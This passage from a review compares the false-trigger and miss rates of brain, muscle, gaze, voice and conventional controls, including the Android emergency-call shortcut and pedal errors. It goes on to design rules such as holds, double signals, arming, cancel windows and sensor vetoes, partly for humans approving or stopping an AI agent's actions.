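Fifteen people steered a robot arm towards a target by moving their own hand. In 30% of attempts, an error made the robot stop and rise by 5 centimetres. If the decoder then detected an error-related potential, the robot lowered again and the participant regained control. Participants regained control this way in 70% of the attempts with errors. In 86.8% of the attempts without errors, the decoder correctly detected no error-related potential.

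Attempts without errors lasted 2.02 seconds on average, so an hour of continuous movement would contain about 1,780 of them. With false detections in 13.2% of them, there would be at least 235 false detections an hour. The robot did not react to false detections in the experiment, so participants never experienced their effects. About 69% of the attempts with a detection contained a real error, but that share would have been about 5% if the robot had failed in only 1% of attempts.

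The 70% may also include some chance detections. A detection counted as correct if it came at any time after the error, so there could be about five seconds in which a false detection would count as correct. At the false-detection rate in error-free attempts, this would happen after roughly 30% of errors. However, every participant had a large cluster of detections within a second of the error, so most were probably genuine.

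### From recordings to live detection

*IntEr-HRI Competition* (Chari, Kueper and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to detect errors that people felt rather than saw. Participants wore a motorised brace that helped bend and straighten their arm. During some movements, the brace did the wrong thing for a quarter of a second. Competing teams trained their software on recordings from eight people, and the best three teams then tried to detect errors in a live EEG stream.

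The three finalists' balanced accuracy averaged around 90% on recordings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors detected and the share of error-free cases correctly ignored, so a program that never detects anything scores 50%. In the live test, two finalists detected no errors, and the winner's balanced accuracy averaged less than 80%.

The live test used a person from the earlier recordings, but the teams could not recalibrate their software on the day. Chari and colleagues mainly blame the weakness of EEG signals and how much they vary between sessions, even for the same person. Another possible reason is that the software learned to detect brain activity related to squeezing a ball. Participants squeezed a ball whenever they felt an error during the training recordings, but the participant in the live test did not squeeze it for half of the test.

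The live test had one participant and only 20 errors, so it is weak evidence of how well the winning software would work for other people. But like Hariri and colleagues' results with muscle signals, it shows that a decoder that does well on recordings may do much worse live.

Implanted electrodes record clearer signals, but they have not made continuous error detection reliable. *Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces controlling two finger groups* describes a monkey that controlled virtual fingers through a brain implant. Over two days, the system detected 28.1% of errors on average, with a false-positive rate of 4.7%. The researchers had chosen the detection threshold to keep false positives below 5%, which partly explains the low detection rate. The rate ranged from 5.6% in one condition to 57.1% in another.

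These results suggest that error-related potentials are better suited to machines that act in separate, visible steps. Decoding would be much easier with an AI agent that displayed each completed action at a fixed moment than with a robot in constant motion. Even then, the supervisor would have to indicate what should happen next, as supervisors did with hand gestures in DelPreto and colleagues' study.

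### Inner speech

Speech can specify a command much more precisely than an error signal can. Brain implants for speech usually decode attempted speech, in which users try to say the words even if they can't produce intelligible sounds. Attempting to speak can be slow and tiring. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether implants could decode imagined speech instead.

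Four people with ALS or a stroke had tiny electrodes implanted in brain areas that control movement. Imagining words produced patterns similar to those from trying to say them, but weaker. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimated the probability of each of 39 speech sounds and of silence, and a language model turned these estimates into words. Three participants used the system live. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got 14% to 33% of words wrong, depending on the person. With 125,000 words, which two people tried, the error rate ranged from 26% to 54%.

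The participants who tried inner speech preferred it because it took less effort. But these error rates would be a serious problem when supervising a machine. If the decoder missed the word "not" in "do not delete the file", it would turn a refusal into an approval. A few commands that sound very different from one another would be safer than unrestricted speech.

#### Decoding words by accident

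Because attempted and inner speech are similar, an implant could decode words the user never meant to send. Kunz and colleagues found that decoders trained only on attempted speech could decode inner speech better than chance. They then looked for inner speech that participants had not been told to produce.

In one test, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour on a crowded screen. The researchers limited the decoder to number words to make this test possible, but did not tell the participants how to count. The decoder's output tended towards higher numbers as the count progressed. In another test, one participant memorised sequences of three arrows. The researchers could detect the arrows' directions in the brain signals, more clearly when they asked the participant to remember them in words instead of pictures.

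The decoder could not read whole thoughts. When participants thought about prompts such as a favourite film quotation, it produced mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. But gibberish can still trigger a command by mistake. When the researchers asked two participants to clear their minds, the decoder produced an average of 5.8 words per trial for one and 4.6 for the other. Some of these words may have come from stray thoughts and others from decoding errors, but the participants had not intended to send any of them.

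One remedy is to train the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This is possible because attempting to speak also changes the overall level of brain activity in a way that imagining speech does not. This difference appeared even in a participant who could move only their eyes. In tests on recorded brain activity, decoders trained this way largely ignored inner speech and still decoded attempted speech about as well as before. Kunz and colleagues had not yet tested these decoders live.

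#### The unlocking phrase

That remedy would not work for someone who wants to give commands by inner speech, so the researchers made the system suppress all output unless the user first silently said an unlocking phrase. They chose "chittychittybangbang" because it is phonetically complex and unlikely to come up otherwise.

In a live test, one participant silently said 40 sentences, each once with the phrase and once without. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%). The result is promising, but the test was small. Even if none of the 40 trials without the phrase had unlocked the system, the true rate of accidental unlocking could have been as high as about 7% per sentence.

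The phrase was also far more common in the test than it would be in everyday life. Half of the sentences began with it, and the researchers set the language model to match that rate. For someone who rarely used the system, the model would have to assign the phrase a low probability, and the system would then miss more genuine attempts.

The trials without the phrase all contained other silent sentences from a 50-word vocabulary. They did not cover a day of reading, conversation and daydreaming. Kunz and colleagues found that listening and silent reading also produce patterns similar to those of attempted speech, so the system might unlock when the user reads the phrase on a screen or hears someone say it.

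## Buttons, pedals, speech and gaze for comparison

Ordinary controls fail too. People press buttons by accident, step on the wrong pedal and wake voice assistants without meaning to. A muscle or brain signal can be useful without being perfect, but a designer should know how its reliability compares with that of the inputs it would replace.

### The emergency shortcut on Android phones

In 2021, Google added a shortcut to its Android 12 phone software that calls the emergency services when someone presses the power button five or more times. It can help a person who has no time to unlock the phone, but the button can also get pressed in a pocket or bag, according to the technology news site TNW. Manufacturers rolled out the update at different speeds, so the accidental calls only became a national problem in the UK in 2023.

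Devon and Cornwall Police received 169 silent calls to 999, the UK emergency number, between midnight and 7 p.m. on Sunday 18 June that year. The force's *Silent 999 calls* reports that such calls had risen by 25% in four weeks. The force told the BBC that each call took about 20 minutes to handle, so the 169 calls meant about 56 hours of work, enough to occupy three people for the whole 19 hours. In neighbouring Dorset, accidental calls rose by 112%. Dorset Police's *Police ask 999 callers to stay on the line* (2023) estimates that they took more than 1,000 staff hours in May, which at 20 minutes each implies about 3,000 calls, or 100 a day.

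People also dial by accident in other ways, so the shortcut did not cause all of these calls. Cleveland Police had over 1,000 more abandoned calls in May 2023 than in May 2022 and named the shortcut as one of the causes. North American call centres reported similar problems. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison urges Google to resolve issue* (2023) blamed an Android update for many hundreds of accidental calls a day across the state. In Canada, Strathcona County's *Increase in non-emergency calls to 9-1-1* (2023) put accidental calls of all kinds at almost 26% of the total for the first five months of that year. The City of Calgary's *Review your phone's emergency settings to reduce accidental calls to 9-1-1* puts the share at up to 20% at times, which could mean 600 of the more than 3,000 calls a day.

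Such an accident is rare for any one phone. If 500,000 phones had shared Dorset's 3,000 accidental calls equally, each would have made one about every 14 years. Few owners would notice a problem, and a small trial might miss it. By the 3 ÷ T rule, a manufacturer would need about 365,000 hours without an accidental call to show that the rate was this low, equivalent to 500 people carrying the phone for a month. Even a rate that looks excellent for one phone can produce many accidental calls across all phones, and the same would be true of an approval gesture on a million wristbands.

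Dorset Police's figures exclude 79 calls in May that raised concerns for the caller's welfare, for example because of domestic abuse. So only about one in 40 of these calls came from somebody who might need help. Operators still follow up every one, because ignoring a real emergency is much worse than wasting 20 minutes. But the wasted time adds up and delays the response to other callers.

Google told the BBC that manufacturers were responsible for how the shortcut worked on their phones and that it expected them to release a fix soon. Until then, it advised people to turn the shortcut off, which prevents accidental calls but also makes it unavailable to anyone who later needs it. Cleveland Police said that by July users could manually install an update that stopped the shortcut from dialling automatically.

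### The wrong pedal

Drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake. *Pedal Misapplication Study* (Ekambaram, Frox and colleagues, 2023) defines pedal misapplication as any use of the wrong pedal. The car then carries out a wrong command even though the sensor works perfectly. More effort usually makes a signal easier to decode, but a driver who believes they are braking may press harder as the car speeds up, which makes the mistake worse.

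Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2012) found 2,411 such crashes in North Carolina between 2004 and 2008, about 40 a month. Police crash reports had no code for the error, so analysts searched the written descriptions. Yet the NHTSA project estimated only 15 a month for the whole country, based on the sources available, and its researchers warned that this could be too low. Ekambaram and colleagues cite a later NHTSA figure of about 16,000 a year, or more than 1,300 a month. None of these figures is an error rate per press, because nobody counts the presses or the mistakes that don't cause a crash.

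Ekambaram and colleagues note that drivers who press the wrong pedal often claim to have pressed the correct one, so investigators have to look at camera footage or check the controls. After complaints that Toyota cars were accelerating by themselves, investigators found that some accelerator pedals stuck or got trapped under floor mats, but data recorders in the cars pointed to driver error in most cases. People's reports may be similarly unreliable when researchers ask them whether a decoder registered the right command.

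In North Carolina, drivers under 20 and those aged 85 or over each had about five times as many wrong-pedal crashes as expected from their share of licensed drivers. More than half of the crashes happened in parking lots or driveways. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as others to press the wrong pedal, which led Japan to propose an international rule.

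#### When the car overrides the driver

Under UN Regulation No. 175, a car can suppress the driver's input. The United Nations (2024) lists the regulation as in force since 23 June 2025, with 59 parties. *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026), an outline by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes the test. A car stands 1.0 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle, and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 kilometres an hour and at least 30% slower than it would have been going without the obstacle. A revised version also covers small trucks and cars with automatic transmissions that are creeping forward.

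The car infers the driver's intention from context. Full acceleration is normal on an open road but probably a mistake a metre from a wall. The regulation applies only to the accelerator, so a false alarm usually stops the car from moving off when the driver wants it to, whereas ignoring the brake by mistake could kill someone.

Such a narrow condition limits false alarms but misses many real errors. Canada examined 14 collisions caused by pedal misapplication and found that only a few would have triggered a system built to the regulation, according to UN minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Regulators are now studying whether to broaden the conditions. Manufacturers already sell cars with similar systems, but no vehicle had yet been certified under the regulation, according to a list published on the same site in May 2026.

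According to Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*, Japan will require devices that prevent pedal misoperation in domestic vehicles from September 2028 and in imported ones a year later. South Korea will require them in passenger cars from January 2029.

### Voice assistants

A smart speaker listens continuously for a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", and treats what follows as a command. *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) measured how often speakers wake by accident. The researchers played 134 hours of television shows to devices running four voice assistants, twice in the US beginning in November 2019 and twice in the UK beginning in January 2020. A camera recorded when each device lit up, and they counted an activation as accidental if the wake word did not appear in the subtitles around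 that moment.

The highest rate they report is 0.95 accidental activations an hour. Over the whole US test, even the worst device, the Invoke speaker with Microsoft's Cortana assistant, had a lower rate. It woke at 54 different points in the shows. The researchers counted a point only once if it woke the speaker in both rounds, so there were between 54 and 108 accidental activations in 268 hours, or 0.2 to 0.4 an hour. In a home with 16 hours of similar talk a day, that would be about three to six daily.

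Most homes are quieter than a constantly running television, so they should have fewer false triggers. But the researchers also excluded every activation where a character said the wake word. For the purposes of control, these are false triggers too, because the speaker's owner has not given a command when an actor says "computer".

How often a smart speaker wakes by accident depends partly on its wake word. Dubois and colleagues found that Amazon's speakers woke by accident less often when set to "Alexa" than the older model did when set to "Echo". *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), which describes tests with 24-hour sets of recordings, reports that the word "computer" itself came up very often in readings from the *Wall Street Journal*. Sounds other than speech can also wake a speaker. A car horn in *The Simpsons* triggered "Alexa", and a ringing phone in another show triggered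 "Amazon".

A smart speaker that activates by accident still has to detect a command it can act on. This protects people well if the command is a full sentence, such as a request to buy a particular product. It would protect them much less if an AI agent needed only a "yes" to proceed, because the word comes up in almost any conversation.

These measurements are also around seven years old, and companies can change wake-word software at any time. Some of the Amazon speakers seemed to adapt during the study, since several passages that reliably woke them in November no longer did in February. The results are therefore a rough guide to how often speakers woke in 2020, and today's rates could be quite different.

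### Looking is not choosing

Eye tracking lets people point at something on a screen very quickly, but they also have to look at things they do not want to select. Interface designers call this the Midas touch problem. A common solution is dwell time, where the system selects an item only after the user has looked at it for a set period, often around half a second.

A longer dwell time prevents some accidental selections but slows every intended one. *EyeTAP* (2020) describes a keyboard that requires a longer look at letters that are unlikely to follow the previous one. A decoder should similarly require stronger evidence for commands that people rarely give. Dwell selection also has an advantage over a button press, because the user can cancel by looking away before the selection goes through. *Look-and-Twist* (2024) suggests this as a reason several studies found dwell selection more accurate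 than other methods, although one study did not.

Dwell selection works worst on items that take a while to understand. *Interaction Design of Dwell Selection Toward Gaze-based AR/VR Interaction* (2022) gives the example of a target that combines text and an image. An approval prompt has the same problem if the button describes the action, because someone reading the description carefully could approve the action before reaching the end.

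In *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing*, Dastgheib and Pourmahdian (2026) compared selecting a target by looking at it for half a second (dwell) with pointing by hand and clicking. Sixty-nine people selected highlighted targets, and 19.1% of dwell attempts ended in an error, compared with 1.8% of attempts by hand. Almost all the dwell errors were false activations, whereas most of the hand errors were clicks that missed the target.

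However, participants in this study used an ordinary mouse in both conditions, not an eye tracker. In the "gaze" condition, the software added delay, jitter and brief freezes to imitate one. The results are therefore better evidence about selecting things with an imprecise pointer than about selecting them with eyes that wander. Participants could look anywhere without selecting anything, so the experiment may have missed much of the Midas touch problem.

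#### Confirming with a pinch

Some headsets use the eyes only for pointing and have the user pinch a finger and thumb together to select. Looking around then selects nothing, but the user has to be looking at the target when they pinch. *Sticky and Magnetic* (Collins, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes late triggers, where the eyes have already left the target when the user pinches, from early triggers, where the user pinches before the eyes reach it. Someone who means to refuse a request but pinches while still looking at the "approve" button could approve it by mistake.

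Collins and colleagues tested two remedies on a Samsung headset with nine people experienced at selecting by gaze and pinch. One kept a target selected for 50 milliseconds after the eyes had left it. The other surrounded each target with an invisible zone in which a pinch still counted. Both rescued selections that would otherwise have failed, but neither significantly changed the final error rate. With the invisible zones, people pinched earlier and aimed less carefully, apparently because they had learned that the system would correct them. The researchers warn that this habit could lead to unintended selections when targets are close together.

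The study had only nine participants and did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit. It does suggest that designers should measure errors again after adding error correction, instead of taking the old total and subtracting the errors that the correction would have fixed.

### Published error rates for switches

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have long needed estimates of how often operators use a control wrongly. A standard source is the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, which Swain and Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. It gives these human error probabilities, meaning the chance of a mistake each time someone performs the action:

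| Mistake | Probability |
|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong control among similar ones identified only by labels | 0.3% |
| Choosing the wrong control when they are arranged in clear functional groups | 0.1% |
| Turning a knob the wrong way when it follows the usual convention | 0.05% |
| Turning it the wrong way when it breaks a strong convention | 5% |
| The same, under high stress | 50% |

A badly designed knob in an emergency is thus 1,000 times as likely to be turned the wrong way as a conventional one. These numbers are uncertain because Swain and Guttmann had little direct data and relied heavily on expert judgement. They say the first two estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction. They were writing about trained operators at control panels, so the figures may not apply to someone tapping a phone on a train.

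They are still useful for comparison with the newer signals. The wristband that Kaifosh and Reardon tested classified a held index-finger pinch as a held middle-finger pinch 5.7% of the time, about 19 times the handbook's figure for choosing the wrong labelled switch.

The table below combines results from this comparison and from the earlier tests of bodily signals. Figures in each column share a unit, but the test conditions differ, so only large differences mean much. The table omits pedals because their error rate per hour or per press is unknown.

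| Control | False triggers per hour | Intended commands that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, all accidental emergency calls, if Dorset had 500,000 phones | 0.000008 | unknown |
| Implanted brain interface for calling a caregiver at night | about 0.01 | about 20% |
| Worst smart speaker in the US test by Dubois and colleagues | 0.2–0.4 | unknown |
| Eyebrow switch | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| On-screen keyboard controlled by EEG | 4.5 | 0.7% |
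| Labelled switch on a control panel, wrong choices only | unknown | 0.3% |
| Mouse, tested by Dastgheib and Pourmahdian | unknown | 1.8% |
| Muscle-controlled prosthetic hand in its usual socket | unknown | 13% |
| Simulated gaze with a half-second dwell | unknown | 19.1% |

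## Confirming a command and combining signals

Designers without a better signal can still reduce false triggers by adding rules to the decoder. A rule may require the person to hold or repeat the signal, limit when the system accepts commands, or require two sensors to detect the same command. Each rule adds delay, missed commands or effort for the person.

### Supervising a robot with two signals

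DelPreto and colleagues paired a weak signal with a stronger one in an experiment with seven untrained supervisors. A robot arm carried an unplugged drill to one of three targets on a mock aircraft fuselage. At the start of each trial, a light showed the supervisor the correct target for half a second. The robot then chose a target at random, with a 70% chance of being right, and began to move.

This first movement revealed the robot's choice, so the EEG decoder checked for an error-related potential in the brain signals from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the arm left the table. If it detected one, the robot stopped and a light marked the chosen target. The supervisor then moved the selection left or right by bending the right wrist one way or the other, and the selection became final 3.5 seconds after the last gesture. A gesture at any other time also stopped the robot, even if the EEG decoder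 had detected nothing.

The robot chose the correct target on its own in 69.5% of trials, and reached it in 97.3% after the supervisors' corrections. The EEG decoder was right only 54% of the time. If that figure counts all trials equally, a decoder that never detected an error would have done better, because it would have been right whenever the robot chose correctly, or about 70% of the time. The researchers had trained the decoder on just three sessions with two other people, and the brain signals were noisier than they expected.

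The muscle signals were much more reliable. The decoder correctly identified 65.8% of left gestures and 85.2% of right ones, and it rarely confused the two. Most misses occurred when a supervisor made several gestures in quick succession. In over five hours, the decoder registered 17 gestures that nobody had made, or about 3.4 an hour. It made 80 predictions a second, so about one prediction in 85,000 was a false trigger. But the supervisors were sitting behind a robot the whole time, and the rate could be much higher during housework.

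The experiment suggests that a poor signal can be harmless if it only pauses the machine and a better signal determines what happens next. A false EEG detection delayed the task by a few seconds, and supervisors could make up for a missed one with a gesture. It is unclear whether the EEG helped at all, because nobody did the task with gestures alone. It did not obviously save time. Trials took 8.2 seconds longer than undisturbed ones when the EEG decoder stopped the robot and the supervisor corrected it, and 5.6 seconds longer when the supervisor interrupted by gesture.

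### Smoothing and holding

The muscle decoder in this experiment smooths its output using the latest 12 classifications, which cover 150 milliseconds. It registers a gesture when at least 60% of them are something other than rest and at least 60% are the same gesture. In a separate test with 345 prompted gestures, it registered exactly one correct gesture 92.8% of the time. Without smoothing, this would have fallen to 77.7%, mostly because the decoder would have registered many gestures more than once, which would make a menu scroll too far.

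This smoothing adds only about a tenth of a second. Most of the delay in the experiment came from the decoder, which was designed to wait until a gesture was near the middle of a 1.2-second window. As a result, it registered gestures about 1.1 seconds after they began.

Holding applies the same idea over a longer time. A timer starts when the decoder's score passes the threshold and resets if the score drops below it. The system issues the command when the timer reaches the required hold time. Because the score for a genuine signal fluctuates, designers often add a second, lower threshold. The timer then starts when the score passes the upper threshold but resets only if the score falls below the lower one, which engineers call hysteresis.

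Requiring the user to hold a signal works well against brief disturbances. Suppose the lengths of accidental signals follow an exponential distribution with an average of a quarter of a second. A one-second hold would then let through e^(−4) of them, or about 2%, and reduce 3.4 false triggers an hour to about 0.06. It would not block a yawn that lasts two seconds. The hold also delays every intended command, as dwell selection does, and a weak signal may drop out before the timer finishes.

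A designer can choose a signal that people rarely sustain by accident. *Development of a Brain–Computer Interface Toggle Switch with Low False-Positive Rate* (Han, Kim and Im, 2020) describes a switch that users operate by holding their breath for a few seconds. A sensor detects the breath-hold from changes in the pulse. This delay may be acceptable for turning a system on, but not for stopping a moving machine. Switches based on eye movements respond faster, but some patients cannot control their eyes.

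### Requiring the signal twice

Suppose a decoder produces r false triggers an hour, and the designer decides that a command needs two triggers within a time t. A false trigger now has an effect only if another follows within t. If false triggers are independent and fairly rare, the chance of this is about r × t, so:

false double triggers per hour ≈ r × (r × t) = r² × t

If a gesture is falsely triggered 3.4 times an hour and a command requires two gestures within two seconds, there would be about one false command every 156 hours, compared with one every 18 minutes for a single gesture.

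An intended command also needs two successful detections, so a detection rate of 85% falls to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. For the supervisors' left gesture, the rate would fall from 65.8% to 43%. The real figures would probably be lower, because their decoder had trouble with gestures in quick succession. Allowing five seconds between the two gestures might help, and would raise the rate of false commands only to about 0.016 an hour.

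*TeethTap* (2021) reports a test of an earpiece that detects tooth taps. Eleven people talked, wrote, walked or ran, and ate or drank, while a researcher asked them at ten random moments to tap their back teeth three times. The earpiece produced no false triggers but missed 23 of 133 triple taps, or 17%. In an earlier test, it had recognised the same gesture 99.1% of the time. Like Eddy and colleagues, its designers had deliberately accepted more misses to avoid false triggers.

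#### When false triggers share a cause

The formula assumes that false triggers are independent, but chewing, talking and loose electrodes tend to cause several in a row. During a meal, for example, each bite usually comes about a second after the last.

The effect is large even if only a few false triggers share a cause. The table starts with 3.4 single false triggers an hour and varies the chance that the same cause produces another within two seconds.

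| Chance of a second trigger from the same cause | False double triggers per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 0.006 | 156 hours |
| 1% | 0.04 | 25 hours |
| 10% | 0.35 | 2.9 hours |
| 50% | 1.7 | 35 minutes |

If one false trigger in ten leads to another, false commands are more than 50 times as common as the formula predicts. A designer therefore has to measure the rate of double triggers directly.

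Mohapatra, Aroudi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-verbal Hands-free Control for Smart Glasses using Teeth Clicks*, built glasses that detect single and double tooth clicks from vibrations at the nose. They note that chewing and speaking can produce similar signals, and they included both in their data. But the dataset, from 21 people, has 840 one-second samples of speech and only 60 of chewing. The system classified clicks and other activity from new users with 93% balanced accuracy, but with so little chewing in the data, this is weak evidence of how it would perform during a whole meal.

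Using two different gestures helps if the same accident is unlikely to produce both, but this can be hard to arrange. When people in DelPreto and colleagues' study bent the wrist one way, the opposing muscle also became active, and a decoder could have classified the movement as a left gesture followed by a right one. The researchers had to train their decoder to avoid this. An unusual rhythm, such as the ventilator-paced sequence for calling a caregiver, is another option, but it takes longer to produce.

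### Arming before acting

A system can ignore commands until the user arms it with a separate signal. The user then gives commands normally until they disarm the system or it disarms itself after a set time. This suits people who give many commands in one sitting, because they don't have to confirm each one.

The approach grew out of problems with brain interfaces that use flickering lights. *The hybrid BCI* (2010) describes a motorised hand brace that opened or closed when the user looked at one of two such lights. During rest periods, ten users triggered it accidentally four to five times a minute. The researchers then added a brain switch that turned the lights on or off when users imagined a brisk foot movement, which roughly halved the accidental triggers. Only about 77% of the switch's own activations were intended.

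An eye signal worked better in *A Hybrid BCI Based on SSVEP and EOG for Robotic Arm Control* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020), where users enabled a robot arm by blinking three times within 1.2 seconds. Electrodes near the eyes detected the blinks, and the user then chose among 15 flickering buttons. Across 11 people, false triple blinks averaged 0.01 a minute, or less than one an hour, and only two participants had any. However, each person's test was short, and participants were concentrating on the buttons. Zhu and colleagues warn that tired users may confuse deliberate and accidental blinks over longer periods.

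The benefit of arming depends on how long the system stays armed after an accident:

false commands per idle hour = false armings per hour × hours armed each time × false triggers per hour while armed

Suppose a system arms by accident 0.7 times an hour and makes 4.5 false commands a minute while armed. If it stays armed for a minute each time, it makes about 3.2 false commands an hour, compared with 270 if it were always armed. Disarming after ten seconds reduces this to about 0.5, but users who pause to think will often have to arm the system again.

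This calculation covers only accidental arming. If a user arms the system and forgets to disarm it, the rate returns to the full 4.5 false commands a minute. An armed system therefore needs an obvious indicator as well as a time limit.

### Listening only while a request is pending

If a person uses a signal only to answer an AI agent's requests, and not for an emergency stop, the agent can ignore the signal when no request is pending. *Feasibility of a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface for Advanced Functional Electrical Therapy* describes a system that electrically stimulates a user's muscles to help them grasp objects. The user selects an object by looking at a flickering light and then has five seconds to imagine the movement. The system ignores imagined movements outside this window, so users can move freely between attempts without triggering the stimulation.

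For an approval prompt that stays open for ten seconds, the chance of at least one false trigger is:

1 − e^(−3.4 × 10 ÷ 3,600) ≈ 0.9%

So about one prompt in 106 would receive an accidental approval if the person did nothing. This may be tolerable for moving a file but not for deleting one. The risk also adds up over repeated prompts. If the agent required two gestures within two seconds, the chance would fall to about 1 in 60,000, provided false triggers were independent.

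The 0.9% figure is too low if false triggers are more common while a prompt is open than at other times. The prompt itself may cause some, because people lean forward to read it, reach for a mouse or mention it to a colleague. However, the 3.4 false triggers an hour include both left and right gestures, so the risk would be lower if only one of them meant "approve".

A genuine signal meant for something else can also fall within the window. The robot supervisors' gestures took about 1.1 seconds to register, so if one prompt immediately replaced another, the system could mistake approval of the first for approval of the second. It could avoid this by ignoring gestures that began before the new prompt appeared.

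A shorter window reduces false triggers further but requires more precise timing. Zhu and colleagues describe an earlier wheelchair switch that accepted a blink only if it coincided with the flash of a button. Two such blinks started the chair, with no false starts. One blink stopped it, with 0.18 false stops per minute of movement, or about 11 an hour. This design made starting harder than stopping, which is sensible if an unwanted start is more dangerous than an unwanted stop.

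### Cancelling a command

A system can also show the decoded command and carry it out unless the person cancels within a set time. Zhu and colleagues' robot arm marks the chosen button in red for 1.9 seconds, and the user can cancel by winking. In tests, the system detected 93.5% of requested winks and registered a wink in 0.46% of cases where participants had not been asked to wink.

Buttons chosen by brain signal were wrong 7.9% of the time. If users noticed every mistake and winked to cancel it, the system would miss 6.5% of the winks and so carry out wrong commands only about 0.5% of the time. However, the cancel period takes up more than a third of each 5.5-second cycle.

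The calculation is optimistic about the user because the screen told participants before each block of trials whether to wink, so they did not have to notice an error and react within 1.9 seconds. In a more realistic test, six people tried to pick up an object with the arm, both with and without the cancel command. The arm carried out significantly fewer commands when they could cancel, so the feature seems to help in use.

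Zhu and colleagues combined this with repetition for one command. The arm returned to its starting position only if the user selected the reset button in two consecutive cycles. If wrong selections were spread evenly over the other 14 buttons, a user would select "reset" by accident about once in 177 cycles, but twice in a row about once in 31,000 pairs of cycles. Requiring the second selection increased the time for a deliberate reset from 5.5 to 11 seconds.

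#### Clenching to reject a choice

*NOIR* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) made very unreliable brain signals usable by letting users cancel commands. Three people controlled robots doing household tasks such as wiping up a spill and making pasta. They selected an object by looking at it as it flickered on a screen, then imagined a movement to choose what the robot should do with it. The decoder identified the right object 81% of the time but the right action only 42% of the time, with up to four options for each.

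After a selection, the screen could show a prompt such as "clench if incorrect", followed by a countdown and a half-second window to respond. Tensing the jaw rejected the choice, and doing nothing accepted it. The threshold for detecting a clench was halfway between the strongest signal in three half-second recordings of rest and the weakest in three of clenching. The clench decoder made no errors. No task failed because of a decoding error; failures occurred because people chose the wrong skill or position and then accepted it. People needed 1.83 attempts on average to complete a task, and a successful attempt took about 20 minutes. Human decisions and decoding took up about 80% of that time, partly because of all the confirmations.

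*NOIR 2.0* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) improved the brain decoder and reported 88% accuracy for objects and 61% for skills. If these errors are independent, both choices are right the first time in about 54% of cases, compared with 34% in the original system. The average time for three tasks fell from 14.7 to 8.3 minutes. The clench decoder again scored perfectly, but this time with one healthy participant, who stayed still in a secluded room.

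That score could change considerably for someone who talks, eats or has involuntary muscle spasms. It also covers only half-second windows after a countdown, so it doesn't show how often a jaw signal would trigger falsely over a day. In this design, a missed clench is worse than a false one because it lets a wrong selection go ahead. If the decoder missed 5% of clenches, this would happen in about 2% of the newer system's skill selections, even if the user tried to reject every mistake.

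### Making two sensors agree

The table shows the results of combining two sensors in several ways, if all errors are independent and the person tries to give both signals. The wrist sensor has 3.4 false triggers an hour and detects 85% of commands. The jaw sensor is hypothetical, with one false trigger an hour and 90% of commands detected.

| Rule | False triggers per hour | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
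| Wrist only | 3.4 | 85% |
| Jaw only | 1 | 90% |
| Both within two seconds | 0.004 | 77% |
| Either one | 4.4 | 98.5% |

If two sensors have false-trigger rates r₁ and r₂, and a command requires both to trigger within time t of each other, false commands occur at a rate of about 2 × r₁ × r₂ × t. The factor of 2 appears because either sensor may trigger first. Requiring both signals suits an approval, but a stop is better served by accepting either one. In the robot supervisors' system, for example, a brain response or a gesture could halt the robot.

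Separate sensors are less likely to fail for the same reason than repetitions of one gesture, but they still can. For example, a sneeze tenses the jaw and the arms together, and two electrodes in the same cap may both shift when the wearer lies down.

#### A second sensor as a veto

A second signal can also interrupt the first. In Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues' *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)* (2014), 12 healthy people closed a motorised glove-like device by imagining a grasp. In one condition, they could also reopen it by looking sharply left or right. They were asked to close the hand when they saw a green square and keep it still when they saw a red one. The researchers counted any closure of more than a quarter during a red square as a safety violation.

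With EEG alone, violations occurred during 45.9% of red squares. Adding the eye signal as a veto reduced this to 10.1% and hardly affected intended movements. When the hand was supposed to close, it closed by 60.8% on average with the veto and 63.6% without it.

The improvement depended on frequent effort from participants, who used the eye signal in about 61% of trials. It also depended on the device moving slowly, taking five seconds to close fully, which left participants more than a second to react before it was a quarter closed. The red square showed participants when movement was unwanted, whereas a user at home would have to keep watching the hand.

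#### Learning when the person is ready

In *NeuroCommitSSM*, Sultan, Sangani and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to combine EEG, muscle activity and eye movements into a single score for how ready the person is to act. The network gives less weight to a sensor whose signal is poor or missing. The system then turns the score into a command using a hold period and separate thresholds for switching on and off. Before a robot arm moves, its software also checks that the target is visible and within reach, and that the arm can avoid collisions.

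The system produced 0.75 false commands per 1,000 windows of rest on recordings from people not in its training data. A new window started every quarter of a second, so this would be about 11 false commands per hour of continuous rest. With EEG alone, the rate fell to 0.29 per 1,000 windows, or about four an hour, but balanced accuracy at telling action from rest also fell, from 95% to 79%. A standard neural network produced almost 100 false commands per 1,000 windows under the same conditions.

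This is far fewer false commands than the standard network produced, but still too many for an approval signal. The robot's checks would stop only the false commands that it could not safely carry out. If a false command came while the user was resting and a cup was within reach, the robot could still pick up the cup. Sultan and colleagues tested the arm by replaying recorded signals, so the results also leave out how people would react to its movements.

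### Triggering an autonomous hand

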